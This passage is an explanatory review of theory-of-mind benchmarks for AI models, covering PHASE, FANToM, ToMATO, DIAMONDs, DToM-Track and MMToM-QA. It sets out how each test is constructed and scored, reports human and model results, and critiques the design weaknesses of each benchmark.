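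The judges saw each film's condition and script, as Castelli's raters did, because it's hard to say whether a description is appropriate without knowing the script. An earlier version of the prompt also gave them the range in which human scores usually fall, such as "Expected Intent: 4-5" for the mental-interaction films. Zhang and colleagues removed this range because it pulled the judges' scores towards the human means used for comparison with the models. Without it, the panel's mean intentionality score fell from 2.46 to 2.31. The researchers also checked for favouritism by dropping every score that a judge had given to a model from its own family, and the median score in each condition stayed the same.

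The judges would have to be scoring intentionality about 1.4 points too low on average for the models' true mean to be equally far from the two human groups, which is a large error on a scale of 0 to 5. A much smaller error could change the ranking of the models, because the top five differ by less than half a point on intentionality.

### Animations with programmed goals

If a program gives each shape a goal before animating it, nobody has to judge a description or guess what an animator meant. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) built PHASE (Physically Grounded Abstract Social Events), a set of 500 such animations.

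Each video shows two trapezoids, the agents, moving on a flat surface with walls, circles that they may be able to drag around, and a coloured square in each corner. The agents differ in size and strength, and each sees only part of the surface. The program gives each agent one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the yellow square, keeping the other agent away from the red square, or reaching the other agent. Ying and colleagues sort the resulting pairs of goals into four types:

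| Type | What the agents want | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | Both have the same goal | Friendly |
| Independent | Their goals do not conflict | Neutral |
| Competing | They have conflicting goals for the same object | Adversarial |
| Opposing | One wants to stop the other from reaching its goal | Adversarial |

A physics engine determines what happens when agents collide or pull on the same circle, and viewers need to understand some of this physics to follow the story. In one video, two agents have the goal of moving the pink circle to the yellow square, but the green agent is too big to get past a barrier. The red agent brings the circle around the barrier, and they carry it the rest of the way together. Someone who didn't realise that the green agent was stuck might think it was refusing to help.

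To check whether the agents behave naturally, Ying and colleagues had three people control the same trapezoids by keyboard. Viewers rated how likely humans would be to act like that, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.06 for the videos with human players and 3.98 for the PHASE videos.

An agent's programmed goal is known for certain, but the video may not reveal it. If one agent blocks another early on, viewers may never learn which corner the blocked agent was heading for. So a test with simulated goals still needs a human score to show how much a careful viewer can work out.

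### How SIMPLE infers a goal

Ying and colleagues also wrote a program called SIMPLE (Simulation, Planning and Local Estimation), which does inverse planning with physics included. Each of its hypotheses contains a goal and a strength for each agent, along with how much each agent wants to help or hinder the other. SIMPLE gets the positions of everything in the scene, not the video itself, and then works as follows:

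1. It starts with 15 hypotheses. To choose the goals, it uses a rule of thumb: an agent probably has a certain goal if it achieved that goal or made progress towards it.
2. For each hypothesis, it simulates the whole scene from the opening positions. A planner picks each agent's actions, using only what that agent has been able to see, and the physics engine works out the results.
3. It measures how far the simulated positions are from the real ones at every step and adds up the distances. A smaller total makes the hypothesis more probable.
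4. It picks a short stretch of the scene, usually one where the simulation went badly wrong, and uses the rule of thumb on that stretch to propose a replacement. It tends to keep replacements that fit the whole scene better, but sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it avoid getting stuck on an early guess.
5. After six rounds, it adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that share a goal, which gives the probability of that goal.

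The likelihood in step 3 is

P(observed path | hypothesis) = exp(−β × total distance)

with β = 0.05. A higher β would make SIMPLE less forgiving of mismatches. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model gets its likelihood from how sensible each action is. SIMPLE instead plays out a complete scene and checks how closely it resembles the real one.

For example, suppose the green agent has grabbed the blue circle, which the red agent wants to take to the yellow square. Green may want to bring the circle to the red square, or only to keep it away from the yellow one. The table compares these two goals in two scenes, using distances I made up. It assumes that the goals were equally probable beforehand and that the hypotheses are otherwise the same.

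| Scene | Green's goal | Total distance | Likelihood | Probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green breaks free and heads for the red square | Bring the circle to red | 40 | 0.135 | 0.88 |
| | Keep the circle away from yellow | 80 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Both agents hold on and pull, and nothing moves much | Bring the circle to red | 60 | 0.050 | 0.55 |
| | Keep the circle away from yellow | 64 | 0.041 | 0.45 |

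The relative probability of the two goals depends only on the difference between their totals. In the first scene the difference is 40, which makes one goal exp(0.05 × 40) = 7.4 times as probable as the other. In the second it is 4, and the ratio is only 1.2, because a tug-of-war looks much the same whichever goal green has.

### How people, SIMPLE and Gemini compare

Ying and colleagues recruited 200 people to judge 100 test videos, with 20 people for each video. On average, participants identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relations, compared with about 3% and 33% for random guessing.

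SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's for relations, or for goals in three of the four types of scenario. The exception was competing scenarios, where SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals and people identified 76%. The size of this gap is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for SIMPLE runs from 41% to 77%. SIMPLE often misclassified competition as hindering. In one video, the green agent steals the blue circle from the red agent to put it in a different corner, but SIMPLE's main explanation was that green wanted to keep the circle away from red's corner. Ying and colleagues attribute these errors to the ambiguity of long periods of contact, as in the tug-of-war above.

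They also tested a version of inverse planning without physics, which used only facts such as whether an agent was touching a circle. It was good at detecting when two agents were acting independently, but it identified only 35% of the goals in those scenarios.

Ying and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the videos and had it assign probabilities to each agent's possible goals and to the possible relations. They compared these probabilities with how many people had chosen each answer. The correlation was 0.82 on goals and 0.78 on relations for SIMPLE, but below 0.6 for Gemini and the other alternatives. They take this as evidence that people understand such scenes by simulating them, and that matching visual patterns is not enough.

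I think the result supports SIMPLE as a model of human judgement better than it supports a conclusion about what Gemini lacks. SIMPLE was given the shapes' exact positions, while Gemini had to find them in the video. SIMPLE's planner and physics engine also follow the same rules as the agents in PHASE, so it had an almost perfect model of their behaviour from the start. Human participants completed a tutorial and a quiz on how the agents work, while Gemini was told about the walls and that bigger shapes are heavier, but not that agents have a limited view. Gemini's weaker agreement with people could come from poor vision, missing information or poor reasoning about goals. This Gemini is also older than the two that Zhang and colleagues tested, so its results are little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

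PHASE's questions cover goals and relations but not beliefs, which limits it as a test of theory of mind. The simulator does track what agents believe. An agent may search the wrong part of the surface for a circle it cannot see, and the simulator records where the agent thinks the circle might be. Researchers could use those records to write false-belief questions with known answers.

### Point-light figures

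Point-light displays add a human body to this kind of test by showing a moving person as a few dots on the main joints, without a face or scenery. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made 158 clips of one person and 70 of people interacting, and asked six models to choose the right action or intention from three options. The models averaged 37.6% on the single figures and 35.1% on the interactions, where chance is 33.3%. Two human raters scored about 93%.

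Each model saw only eight consecutive frames, which makes the failure less striking than it looks. At 30 frames per second, eight frames would last about a quarter of a second, hardly enough to tell sitting down from bending over. Most of the labels, such as "walk" or "mop floor", also name an action and not a mental state. The test therefore measures vision more than theory of mind.

### What moving shapes leave out

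Moving shapes let a researcher change one thing at a time. With PHASE, for example, you could widen a gap in a wall so that the green agent fits through, keep both agents' goals the same, and see whether a model still infers that green needs help. This would be very hard with recordings of real people. The shapes also have no smiles, angry voices or revealing remarks that would let a model skip reasoning about what each agent is trying to do.

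In real interaction, words and facial expressions are often the evidence for what someone thinks. A person who says "great idea" with a blank face may mean the opposite, and a model has to combine the words with the face to recognise this. People also have a history with each other. Someone who knows that two colleagues fell out last month will read a short reply between them differently. The triangles have no history before each film starts, so these tests don't measure whether a model can use such knowledge.

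The Frith-Happé films and PHASE also have only two agents. With 36 possible goals each, two agents can have 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations. A third agent with the same possible goals would raise this to 46,656, not counting alliances or cases where one agent helps another only to annoy the third. SIMPLE already needs about 90 simulations per video, and Ying and colleagues list the amount of computation it requires as a limitation.

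Finally, the triangles can't talk to each other. In a group of people, who knows what depends largely on who was present when someone said it, and a silent animation can't show that well.

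## Generated conversations with hidden information

Someone who steps out of a conversation misses what is said while they are away. A test can use this the way the Sally-Anne story uses the moved ball, as long as the test's makers know who learned what. They usually don't know this for recordings of real friends, because one friend may have heard the news the day before and another may have been looking at her phone. Several research groups have therefore had language models write the conversations from a plan that fixes who is present for each remark.

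FANToM (Kim et al., 2023) was an early test of this kind, and later ones borrow from it. It gives only what the characters say to each other, whereas story-based tests such as ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM have a narrator who says who left the room.

### How a character misses a fact

Kim and colleagues had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, write the conversations, and GPT-4 write the questions. The procedure has six steps:

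1. The researchers choose a topic, such as pets, with subtopics such as breed and favourite food, and two or three characters. The prompt tells InstructGPT that the characters have just met at a social event.
2. InstructGPT writes their conversation about one subtopic.
3. A character, chosen at random, leaves for one of 64 listed reasons, such as getting coffee or an expiring parking meter. The prompt reminds InstructGPT to make the exit clear.
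4. The others go on to the next subtopic.
5. The character comes back. The prompt now tells InstructGPT not to mention details of the earlier talk.
6. GPT-4 reads both parts, lists what the others said before the return and did not repeat afterwards, and writes three questions about it.

In the main example, Kailey goes to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her dog, a golden retriever. Kailey returns, and nobody mentions the breed again. The fact question is "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" GPT-4 answers it once from the part of the conversation that Kailey missed, which gives the correct answer (a golden retriever), and once from the part that she heard, which gives only what Kailey could know (no information about the breed).

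The instructions in steps 1 and 5 are important because they keep Kailey from knowing about the dog. She and Linda have just met, so she cannot already know about it, and nobody fills her in when she returns.

### Six questions about one fact

Each fact question leads to six types of question about who knows or believes what:

| Question | Form of the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Free text | She does not know |
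| The same question | Choice of two | "Kailey does not know the breed" |
| Who knows the answer to the breed question? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does this character know the answer to the breed question? | Yes or no, for each character | No for Kailey, yes for the others |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | List of names | Linda, David, Sally |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Does this character know this? | Yes or no, for each character | No for Kailey, yes for the others |

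The middle two types are harder than the last two because the model has to find the fact before working out who knows it.

For the two-choice question, the wrong option is "Kailey believes Linda has a golden retriever". Kim and colleagues designed the wrong options to share more words with the conversation than the right ones, so that a model that only matches words will choose wrongly. InstructGPT, which had written the conversations, picked the right option 17.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

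The researchers score free-text answers automatically. A small language model turns the answer and both options into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the answer counts as correct if it is closer to the right option than to the wrong one. Nonsense, such as a repeated character's name, can also count as correct this way, so the researchers also report word overlap.

Some belief questions are second-order, such as what David thinks Kailey believes about the breed. Most models did slightly better on these than on first-order questions. The second-order questions may not need an extra step of reasoning, which would make this result less odd. David saw Kailey leave, so a model can ignore him and still be right, as it can ignore Anne in the plain Sally-Anne story.

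### How people checked the questions

FANToM has 256 conversations and about 10,000 questions, 703 of which are fact questions. A model can get either the full conversation, which averages 24.5 turns, or a short version, which averages 13.8 turns and covers only one instance of a speaker leaving and returning.

Three crowdworkers read each conversation. Ten conversations received at least one vote as incoherent, though none received a majority, and Kim and colleagues revised all ten. Workers also checked the answers to the two-choice belief questions, which led the researchers to remove about 8.6% of the question sets.

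Some doubtful answers remained in the answer key. In one of the paper's own samples, Anna explains that she got through a very hard workout by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then joins, and Anna mentions that she likes exercising to upbeat songs. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. GPT-4 inferred this from what Gina had heard. Gina might infer it too, but she might just as well have no idea, and nothing in the conversation shows that she made the inference.

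### Why every answer must be right

All six question types depend on knowing who was there when Linda described her dog. A model that has worked this out should get all of them right. If it answers that Kailey doesn't know the breed but then lists her among the people who do, its first answer was probably not based on an understanding of what she missed. Kim and colleagues call such isolated successes "illusory" theory of mind. Their strictest score, written All\*, counts a set of questions as correct only if the model gets every type right. A second score, All, leaves out the free-text question.

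As with ToMi's rule, a model that gets each answer right 90% of the time would get six independent answers all right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An average FANToM set has nearly 14 separate answers, because the yes/no questions repeat for each character and most facts have about two belief questions. With 14 independent answers, the probability of getting them all right falls to 23% (0.9¹⁴).

However, errors are not usually independent. Suppose a model misunderstands who was present in one conversation out of ten, answers every question about it wrong, and makes no other mistakes. It also gets 90% of single answers right, but its all-correct score is 90%. The all-correct score therefore distinguishes a model that understands most situations completely from one that makes scattered mistakes.

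A low score can also have a duller explanation, because the hardest question type sets a limit on it. These are some of the original results, for the short conversations:

| Respondent | Two-choice belief | List of who can answer | All (without free text) | All\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 87.5 | n/a |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 26.6 | 18.4 |
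| ChatGPT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 38.4 | 25.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4 | 78.7 | 53.7 | 26.5 |

GPT-4 gave a fully correct list for only 37.8% of the facts, so it could not have scored more than 37.8 on All\*. A list with one missing or extra name scores zero. The models more often included someone who did not know the fact than left out someone who did, as you'd expect if they confuse what Kailey knows with what the whole conversation contains. Telling the models to think step by step made them wrongly include fewer people, but most models then left out more people who did know.

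The last row gives the best reason to use the strict scores. After training on other FANToM conversations, Flan-T5-XL did as well as people on the two-choice questions, but it got only about half of the sets right with the free-text question excluded. The two-choice score alone would have suggested that the model had reached human level.

The human score is less reliable. The eleven graduate students got 28 of their 32 sets right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 95%. They also skipped the yes/no questions, which seemed redundant after the lists, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake than the models did.

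### The newest FANToM scores

The most recent all-correct scores date from November 2026. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, tested Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The model scored 7.8 on All\* when asked directly, 14.4 when told to think step by step, and 28.0 as part of a larger system that first labels each remark with the characters who heard it.

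The first two figures are close to GPT-4's in 2023, but they come from a small model with its reasoning switched off, so they are weak evidence about whether the best models of late 2026 have improved. No one appears to have published an All\* score for any of those models.

Other recent papers score each question separately, so their numbers look much higher. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 1,805 FANToM questions with two options each. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, got 72.2% right overall. It scored 97.7% on control questions and 77.4% on questions about who had access to the information, but only 24.2% on belief questions, where guessing would score about 50%. On belief questions, the model must have chosen the option with the missed information most of the time, although it could often tell who had missed it.

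I would not treat this as a measure of progress since 2023, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 77.6% overall in the same comparison. But it does show that an average over question types can hide large differences between them.

In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (April 2026), Yi, Zhu and colleagues tried to find out where the difficulty lies. When told to think step by step, GPT-4o averaged 45.3% on FANToM and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 40.5%. The researchers then had the model convert each conversation into a list of formal events, such as someone leaving or telling the others something, and GPT-4o reached 74.7%. The full method adds an ordinary program that goes through the events and records who has heard what, which raised the score to about 80%.

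Yi and colleagues conclude that FANToM mostly tests whether a model can parse a conversation and keep records, and much less whether it can reason about beliefs. Their result supports this, but keeping track of who heard what is a large part of understanding a group conversation, and a person who couldn't do it would make many mistakes about others' beliefs. They also compare their 80% with a human average of 87.5% per question, but that figure is the human score for whole sets. People scored between 90.6% and 93.8% on single question types, so the remaining gap is larger than their comparison suggests.

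### Private thoughts as the answer key

FANToM tests only what people know or believe about facts they may have missed. Their intentions and feelings can't be worked out from who was in the room. Three later tests establish the correct answers in other ways. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) has the models playing the characters write down private thoughts. *DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) uses sums of money that change during a meeting. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces DToM-Track, which schedules changes of mind in advance.

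| Test | What fixes the answer | Speakers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | Who was there when someone stated a fact | Up to 5 at once | 256 conversations, about 10,000 questions |
| ToMATO | What the character's model wrote as a thought | 2 | 753 conversations, 5,401 questions |
| DIAMONDs | The figures that a participant heard | 4 to 7 | 584 conversations, 3,786 questions |
| DToM-Track | The belief assigned to a character before and after a set turn | 2 | 5,794 questions |

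For ToMATO, two copies of Llama-3-70B talk to each other. Each plays a character whose goal and personality the other cannot see. Before each remark, the prompt makes the model complete a thought in brackets. One character's thoughts begin with words such as "I feel", and the other's with words such as "I think that he feels". A program deletes the thoughts before passing the remark to the other copy.

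The deleted thoughts become the answers. Each question picks out a remark and asks what the speaker felt, wanted, intended, believed or knew at that moment, or what the speaker thought the other person felt, and so on. The three wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other points in the conversation. The same model wrote all four options in the same style, so the wording offers few clues to the right answer. Shinoda and colleagues found that 1.16% of the vocabulary in ToMATO's options was statistically linked to an option being right or wrong, compared with 4.49% in FANToM.

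The characters often misjudge each other because they cannot read each other's thoughts. Human judges found a misunderstanding in 51% of the cases they checked when the models could not see each other's thoughts or instructions, compared with 30.5% when the models could see both. The test includes 806 questions about such misunderstandings.

People correctly answered 87.3% of a sample of 480 questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 77.9%, but a closely related model generated the test, so Shinoda and colleagues consider it unfair to compare Llama models with others. GPT-4o mini scored 73.5%.

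The models typically did worse on questions about false beliefs, where one character misreads the other. Averaged over the five kinds of mental state, Llama-3.1-70B scored 73% on second-order questions in general and 65% on those about misunderstandings. People's scores also dropped, from 87% to 81%, so some of these questions may be harder to answer from the text.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. Chung and colleagues reported 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna on a subset of 1,396 ToMATO questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 81.6% in that study and 55.8% in the original one. Since this is nominally the same model, the choice of questions, the prompt or the model version must have affected the scores more than three years of progress in models did.

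### Is a written thought a mental state?

When a language model playing Ethan writes "I think that he feels annoyed", ToMATO treats this as what Ethan thinks. The method has some merit because the model writes the thought first and is told to base the remark on it, so the thought can shape what Ethan says. Asking real people what they were thinking would be expensive and intrusive, and Shinoda and colleagues point out that people often report their own mental processes inaccurately.

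However, the remark may show no trace of the thought. In the paper's example, Ethan admits to his friend Liam that his restaurant is losing money. Liam offers to look over his finances, and Ethan says that he appreciates it but doesn't want to be a burden. The question is how Ethan thinks Liam feels, and the options include concerned and eager to help but slightly worried about getting involved, and concerned but a bit annoyed that Ethan didn't come to him sooner. The second is correct because that is what the model wrote. I would have picked the first, which seems to fit Ethan's worry about being a burden at least as well.

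The prompt also requires the model to write a thought of the chosen kind before every remark. When that thought has to begin with "I feel", the model will make up a feeling even where a person may have no particular feeling, such as when ordering a sandwich.

Shinoda and colleagues tried to remove questions that readers couldn't answer. For 91.7% of the 11,200 candidate questions, most crowdworkers agreed that the marked answer was the only correct one. GPT-4o mini also had to approve each question. Fewer than half of the candidates made it into the test, so GPT-4o mini seems to have rejected thousands that people had accepted. The extra filter makes the remaining answers easier to defend, but it may also have removed the questions that are hardest for models.

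Humans scored 87.3%, which is the best evidence that the thoughts can usually be inferred from the conversation. I think this is enough to make the test usable, but it doesn't show whether a real person in Ethan's place would have had the same thought.

### Numbers that change while people are away

DIAMONDs avoids much of this uncertainty by using questions with numerical answers. A language model first writes a word problem about a meeting, such as four students working out what their science projects will cost, and then writes a later change to each person's figures. A random process turns this into a script by deciding who leaves, who returns and when each change comes up. Two language models solve the problem independently, and the researchers keep it only if the models agree, either immediately or after seeing each other's solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rewrites the script as a conversation.

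In the science fair example, the initial figures add up to $1,015. Four changes follow:

| Change | Effect on the total | Who is there |
|---|---|---|
| Alex needs 5 more handouts | +$10 | Alex, Bella, Diana |
| Chen needs 2 more motors | +$40 | Alex, Bella, Chen |
| Bella needs another set of safety equipment | +$30 | Alex, Bella, Chen |
| Diana needs 2 fewer posters | −$10 | Alex, Bella, Diana |

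The true total is $1,085. Diana was away when the others discussed the motors and the safety equipment, so the total from what she heard is still $1,015. A model that answers $1,085 for Diana has not accounted for her absence.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, answered 80.0% of the questions about the true total correctly. It scored 78.4% on questions about a participant who had heard everything relevant, but only 28.1% when the participant had missed a change. GPT-4o fell from 54.8% to 21.0%. The arithmetic is much the same in all these cases, so poor arithmetic cannot explain a drop of this size. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models fail to ignore parts of the conversation that the participant never heard.

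The example also shows a mistake that is easy to make when building such a test. Chen missed two changes, the extra handouts, which add $10, and the cancelled posters, which subtract $10. These offset each other, so Chen's total of $1,085 is still correct. A question about his total therefore cannot show whether a model noticed that he was away, and it accidentally fails the non-merging condition.

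The scoring rule causes a similar problem. Ghosh and colleagues accept answers within 2% of the key to allow for rounding, which is almost $22 on a total of $1,085. If someone had missed only the change to Alex's handouts, the true total would also be accepted as that person's belief. Both problems make the test easier for a model that ignores absences, so the low scores on false beliefs are, if anything, too high.

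Five graduate students checked a random sample of 66 items and judged about 91% of them valid, so even a model that understands everything should not be expected to score much above 91%.

### Changes of mind at a set turn

DToM-Track requires the model being tested to remember what someone used to believe, whereas the tests so far cover what someone believes at a given point. Nguyen and colleagues adopted ToMATO's method of hidden thoughts and added scheduled changes of belief. Before the conversation starts, a prompt specifies which character will change their mind, at which turn, and from which belief to which. At that turn, the model playing the character has to express the new belief and signal the change with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realised".

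For example, Alex wants to book a restaurant for an anniversary dinner and assumes same-day booking is possible. At turn 4, Alex learns the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The test questions cover what Alex believed before turn 4, what Alex believes now, and when the belief changed.

These are the average scores of six models, with chance at 25%:

| Question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5 |
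| What is the belief after the change? | 63.9 |
| What does one character think the other believes? | 47.2 |
| What does one character wrongly assume about the other? | 44.7 |
| What was the belief before the change? | 27.7 |

The typical error is to lose track of an earlier belief once a new one replaces it. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, about half the rate expected from guessing, so it systematically favoured a wrong option. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with recency bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they heard last.

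That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than in the other tests because no people took part. Language models wrote the conversations, checked that the planned changes had happened, and approved the questions, and there is no human score for comparison. An average of 27.7% could mean that models forget earlier beliefs, or that many of these 340 questions are unclear or have the wrong answer marked. Having a few dozen people answer them would help show which. The strongest model tested was Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 40.9% on these questions, so the result is also weak evidence about leading models in late 2026.

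Another difficulty, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model can find the turn where Alex changes his mind by looking for a signalling phrase such as "Actually". This may be why the questions about timing had the highest scores.

### When being there is not knowing

FANToM's answer key relies on the rule that everyone present knows what was said and everyone absent does not. With real people, either assumption can be wrong. David might be in the room but not paying attention, or he might hear "golden retriever" and forget it by the end of the evening. Kailey might overhear Linda from the coffee machine, or see a photo of the dog on Linda's phone.

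DIAMONDs assumes even more, because its answer key treats whatever Diana could conclude from what she heard as her belief. To believe that the science projects will cost $1,015, she would have to remember the prices and quantities of 14 different items and add them up. A real person asked at the end of the meeting would probably say "about a thousand dollars, I think".

A model might answer every FANToM question correctly because it understands that people learn things by hearing them, or because it applies the rule that anyone in the room knows what was said there. A perfect score doesn't show which, because the test's answer key follows the same rule.

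Zheng and colleagues had a language model write general rules for answering theory-of-mind questions and keep the ones that improved its score. Two other models translated each rule into code, which the researchers ran on thousands of tiny stories in which characters leave, fall asleep, hear lies or look into a box later. They could judge 330 rules, and 286 of those (86.7%) gave a wrong answer in at least one situation within their stated scope. One common mistake was to treat a sleeping character as knowing what happened in the room. A rule's effect on accuracy did not show whether it was wrong.

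The obvious remedy is to include such cases. Zheng and colleagues use pairs of stories that differ in one fact, such as whether a character is awake, and give credit only if the model answers correctly for both stories. FANToM could do the same by having David take a phone call at the table while Linda talks about her dog. The correct answers would be less certain, though, since people might disagree about how much David took in.

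### Announced exits and tidy talk

The argument for testing models with conversations instead of stories is that narrators reveal too much. Kim and colleagues note that a narrator may state outright that Carlos did not see the apple move and so doesn't know where it is. Real conversations rarely contain such hints, so a model has to work out who knows what from what is said. The task is also longer, and *Mind the Perspective* (2026) notes that FANToM's conversations have more characters and subtopics than story-based tests and require a model to keep each character's beliefs separate throughout.

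This is an improvement, but the characters now give some of the hints that the narrator used to give. Everyone who leaves a FANToM conversation says so, with a line like "Hey guys, I'll go grab a coffee", and usually announces their return. DIAMONDs uses the same list of reasons for leaving. A model can therefore find what Kailey missed by looking for a goodbye and a hello. In real groups, people drift away without saying so, or stay but stop listening.

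The returning character would also normally ask what they had missed, and someone would tell them. FANToM's characters often do ask, but the others give only the general topic because the prompt forbids details. This is necessary for the test, since Kailey must stay ignorant, but it removes one of the main ways people in a group keep track of what others know.

The dialogue is also orderly. In the DIAMONDs example, people speak one at a time in complete sentences, and Bella remembers that she needs more safety equipment just after Chen mentions safety. Nobody mishears a price or starts a side conversation. Scores also depend on which model writes the dialogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47.1% overall on conversations that GPT-4o wrote from the scripts, compared with 59.6% on those Claude had written. Ghosh and colleagues left the GPT-4o versions out of the test because they contained errors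 and sounded unnatural.

The tested models also get all the information at once. *AURA* (2026) describes a system that looks for missing information about what a user needs. It found little missing in 400 FANToM questions because the prompt already contained the whole conversation. Someone in a real conversation has to notice what information they lack, and may have to ask Kailey whether she has heard about the dog.

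The human checks address only some of these objections. Crowdworkers confirmed that FANToM's and ToMATO's conversations make sense and that most of the answers they checked are defensible, but nobody asked them whether real people talk this way. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that FANToM covers only small talk between strangers, and they call for tests with friends, families and colleagues, who already know things about each other.

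Announced exits are also hard to avoid in a transcript. If Kailey left silently, a reader could not know she had gone, whereas a camera in the room would show her empty chair.

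## Synthetic video of people in simulated homes and games

Researchers who film real people in a kitchen have to ask or guess what those people want and where they think the coffee is. In a simulator, researchers can decide both before making the video. They give a character a goal, a program works out what someone with that goal and limited knowledge would do, and the simulator renders those actions as video.

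Three of the four main tests of this kind use VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments that Xavier Puig and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its characters walk between rooms, open and close cupboards, and pick up and put down objects. The fourth uses the game Minecraft.

### From a goal to a video

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, made their videos in roughly these steps:

1. A program picks an apartment, puts objects in it, and gives a character a goal, such as getting a bottle of wine.
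2. It represents her beliefs as a probability for each place where an object might be.
3. She sees everything in her current room except what is inside closed containers, and the program updates her beliefs to match.
4. A planner chooses her next action from her goal and her beliefs, without using the wine's true location.
5. The simulator carries out the action and renders the frames, while the program records her goal, her beliefs, the action and the position of every object.

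Steps 3 to 5 repeat as she searches. Suppose she opens the fridge expecting to find wine, but there is none. The record for that moment contains her false belief, so nobody has to infer it from her behaviour.

A second program, which Jin and colleagues call an ideal observer, produces the questions. At each moment, it checks every combination of goal and belief that the character might have. It rules out those that conflict with what she has seen or that would have led the planner to act differently. Each question offers one of the remaining combinations, which is the correct answer, and one that was ruled out.

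Many questions begin with a supposition, such as "If Elizabeth has been trying to get a bottle of wine", though Elizabeth may have been looking for something else. The correct answer is therefore inferred from how the planner usually makes a character with that goal behave, not taken straight from the record.

### The questions in MMToM-QA

MMToM-QA has 134 videos of one person looking for things at home. It asks 600 two-option questions, half about beliefs and half about goals. Each clip comes with a text of about 1,600 tokens that lists what is in every room and cupboard and what the person has done so far. BDIQA, another video test from 2024, asks about beliefs, desires and intentions.

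Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people, who answered a sample of 120 questions with the video and text together, with the text alone, or with the video alone. The table gives the seven types of question, with accuracy in percent for people and for GPT-4V:

| What the person does | Correct answer | People, video and text | People, text only | GPT-4V, video and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is about to open a container that holds the object | Thinks it is there | 95.8 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
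| Is about to open a container that does not hold it | Thinks it is there | 96.7 | 95.8 | 13.0 |
| Passed a container and has not gone back to check it | Thinks it is not there | 100 | 81.3 | 59.0 |
| Ignores one object and walks towards a container with another | Wants the other object | 90.0 | 85.8 | 56.0 |
| Walks towards a container, thinking that a certain object is not in it | Wants something else | 91.7 | 76.7 | 26.7 |
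| Opens a container and closes it without taking anything | Wants something that was not in it | 83.3 | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Heads towards a part of the room with an object still to be found | Wants that object | 88.9 | 68.3 | 52.0 |

The first two rows show how GPT-4V went wrong on beliefs. Its scores were close to those of a respondent that always reported where the object really was, which would be 100% on the first row and 0% on the second.

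### What opening or passing a cupboard implies

One question is whether Mary, who walks from the living room into the kitchen, has been trying to get a bag of chips or a condiment bottle. According to the text, the only bag of chips is in the first kitchen cabinet. There are condiment bottles in the microwave and in a bedroom cabinet, and she opens neither the microwave nor the bedroom cabinet during the clip.

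| What Mary does | If she wants chips | If she wants a condiment bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the apple, wine, plate and water glass on the kitchen table | Makes sense | Makes sense |
| Opens and closes four other cabinets and the dishwasher | Makes sense, since they hold no chips | Makes sense, since they hold no condiment bottle |
| Opens the first cabinet | Makes sense | Makes sense |
| Closes it, leaving the chips inside | Odd | Makes sense |

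Only the last action distinguishes the two goals. Suppose a person who wanted chips would leave them there 5% of the time, perhaps because she overlooked them, and a person who wanted the condiment bottle would leave them there 90% of the time. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the condiment bottle is now 18 times as probable as the chips.

GPT-4V nearly always got this type of question wrong. Jin and colleagues suspect it treats only the objects in the container the person opened as possible goals. It would then fail to account for Mary changing her plan after seeing what was inside.

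Walking past a container without opening it can also show what a character believes. Charles walks past the fridge, checks two cabinets and heads for the dishwasher. If he wants salmon, the correct answer is that he doesn't think there is any in the fridge, because otherwise he would have looked there. This inference is weaker than the one about Mary, because a real person might leave the fridge until last for no particular reason.

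The belief questions also follow a pattern. The correct answer is always that the person expects to find the object in the container if she is about to open it, and that she doesn't if she has passed it. A program with these two rules could answer all 300 belief questions without tracking what anyone had seen. The rules capture something true about how people search, and they work so well here because every character in these videos is searching for something.

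### How BIP-ALM compares two explanations

Jin and colleagues also built a system for this test, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models). It compares the two options by the odds

P(H₁ | actions) / P(H₂ | actions) = L × B × E

where H₁ and H₂ are the two combinations of goal and belief. L is how many times likelier the latest action is under H₁ than under H₂. B is the same comparison for the belief itself, given what the person has seen, and E is the comparison for all earlier actions.

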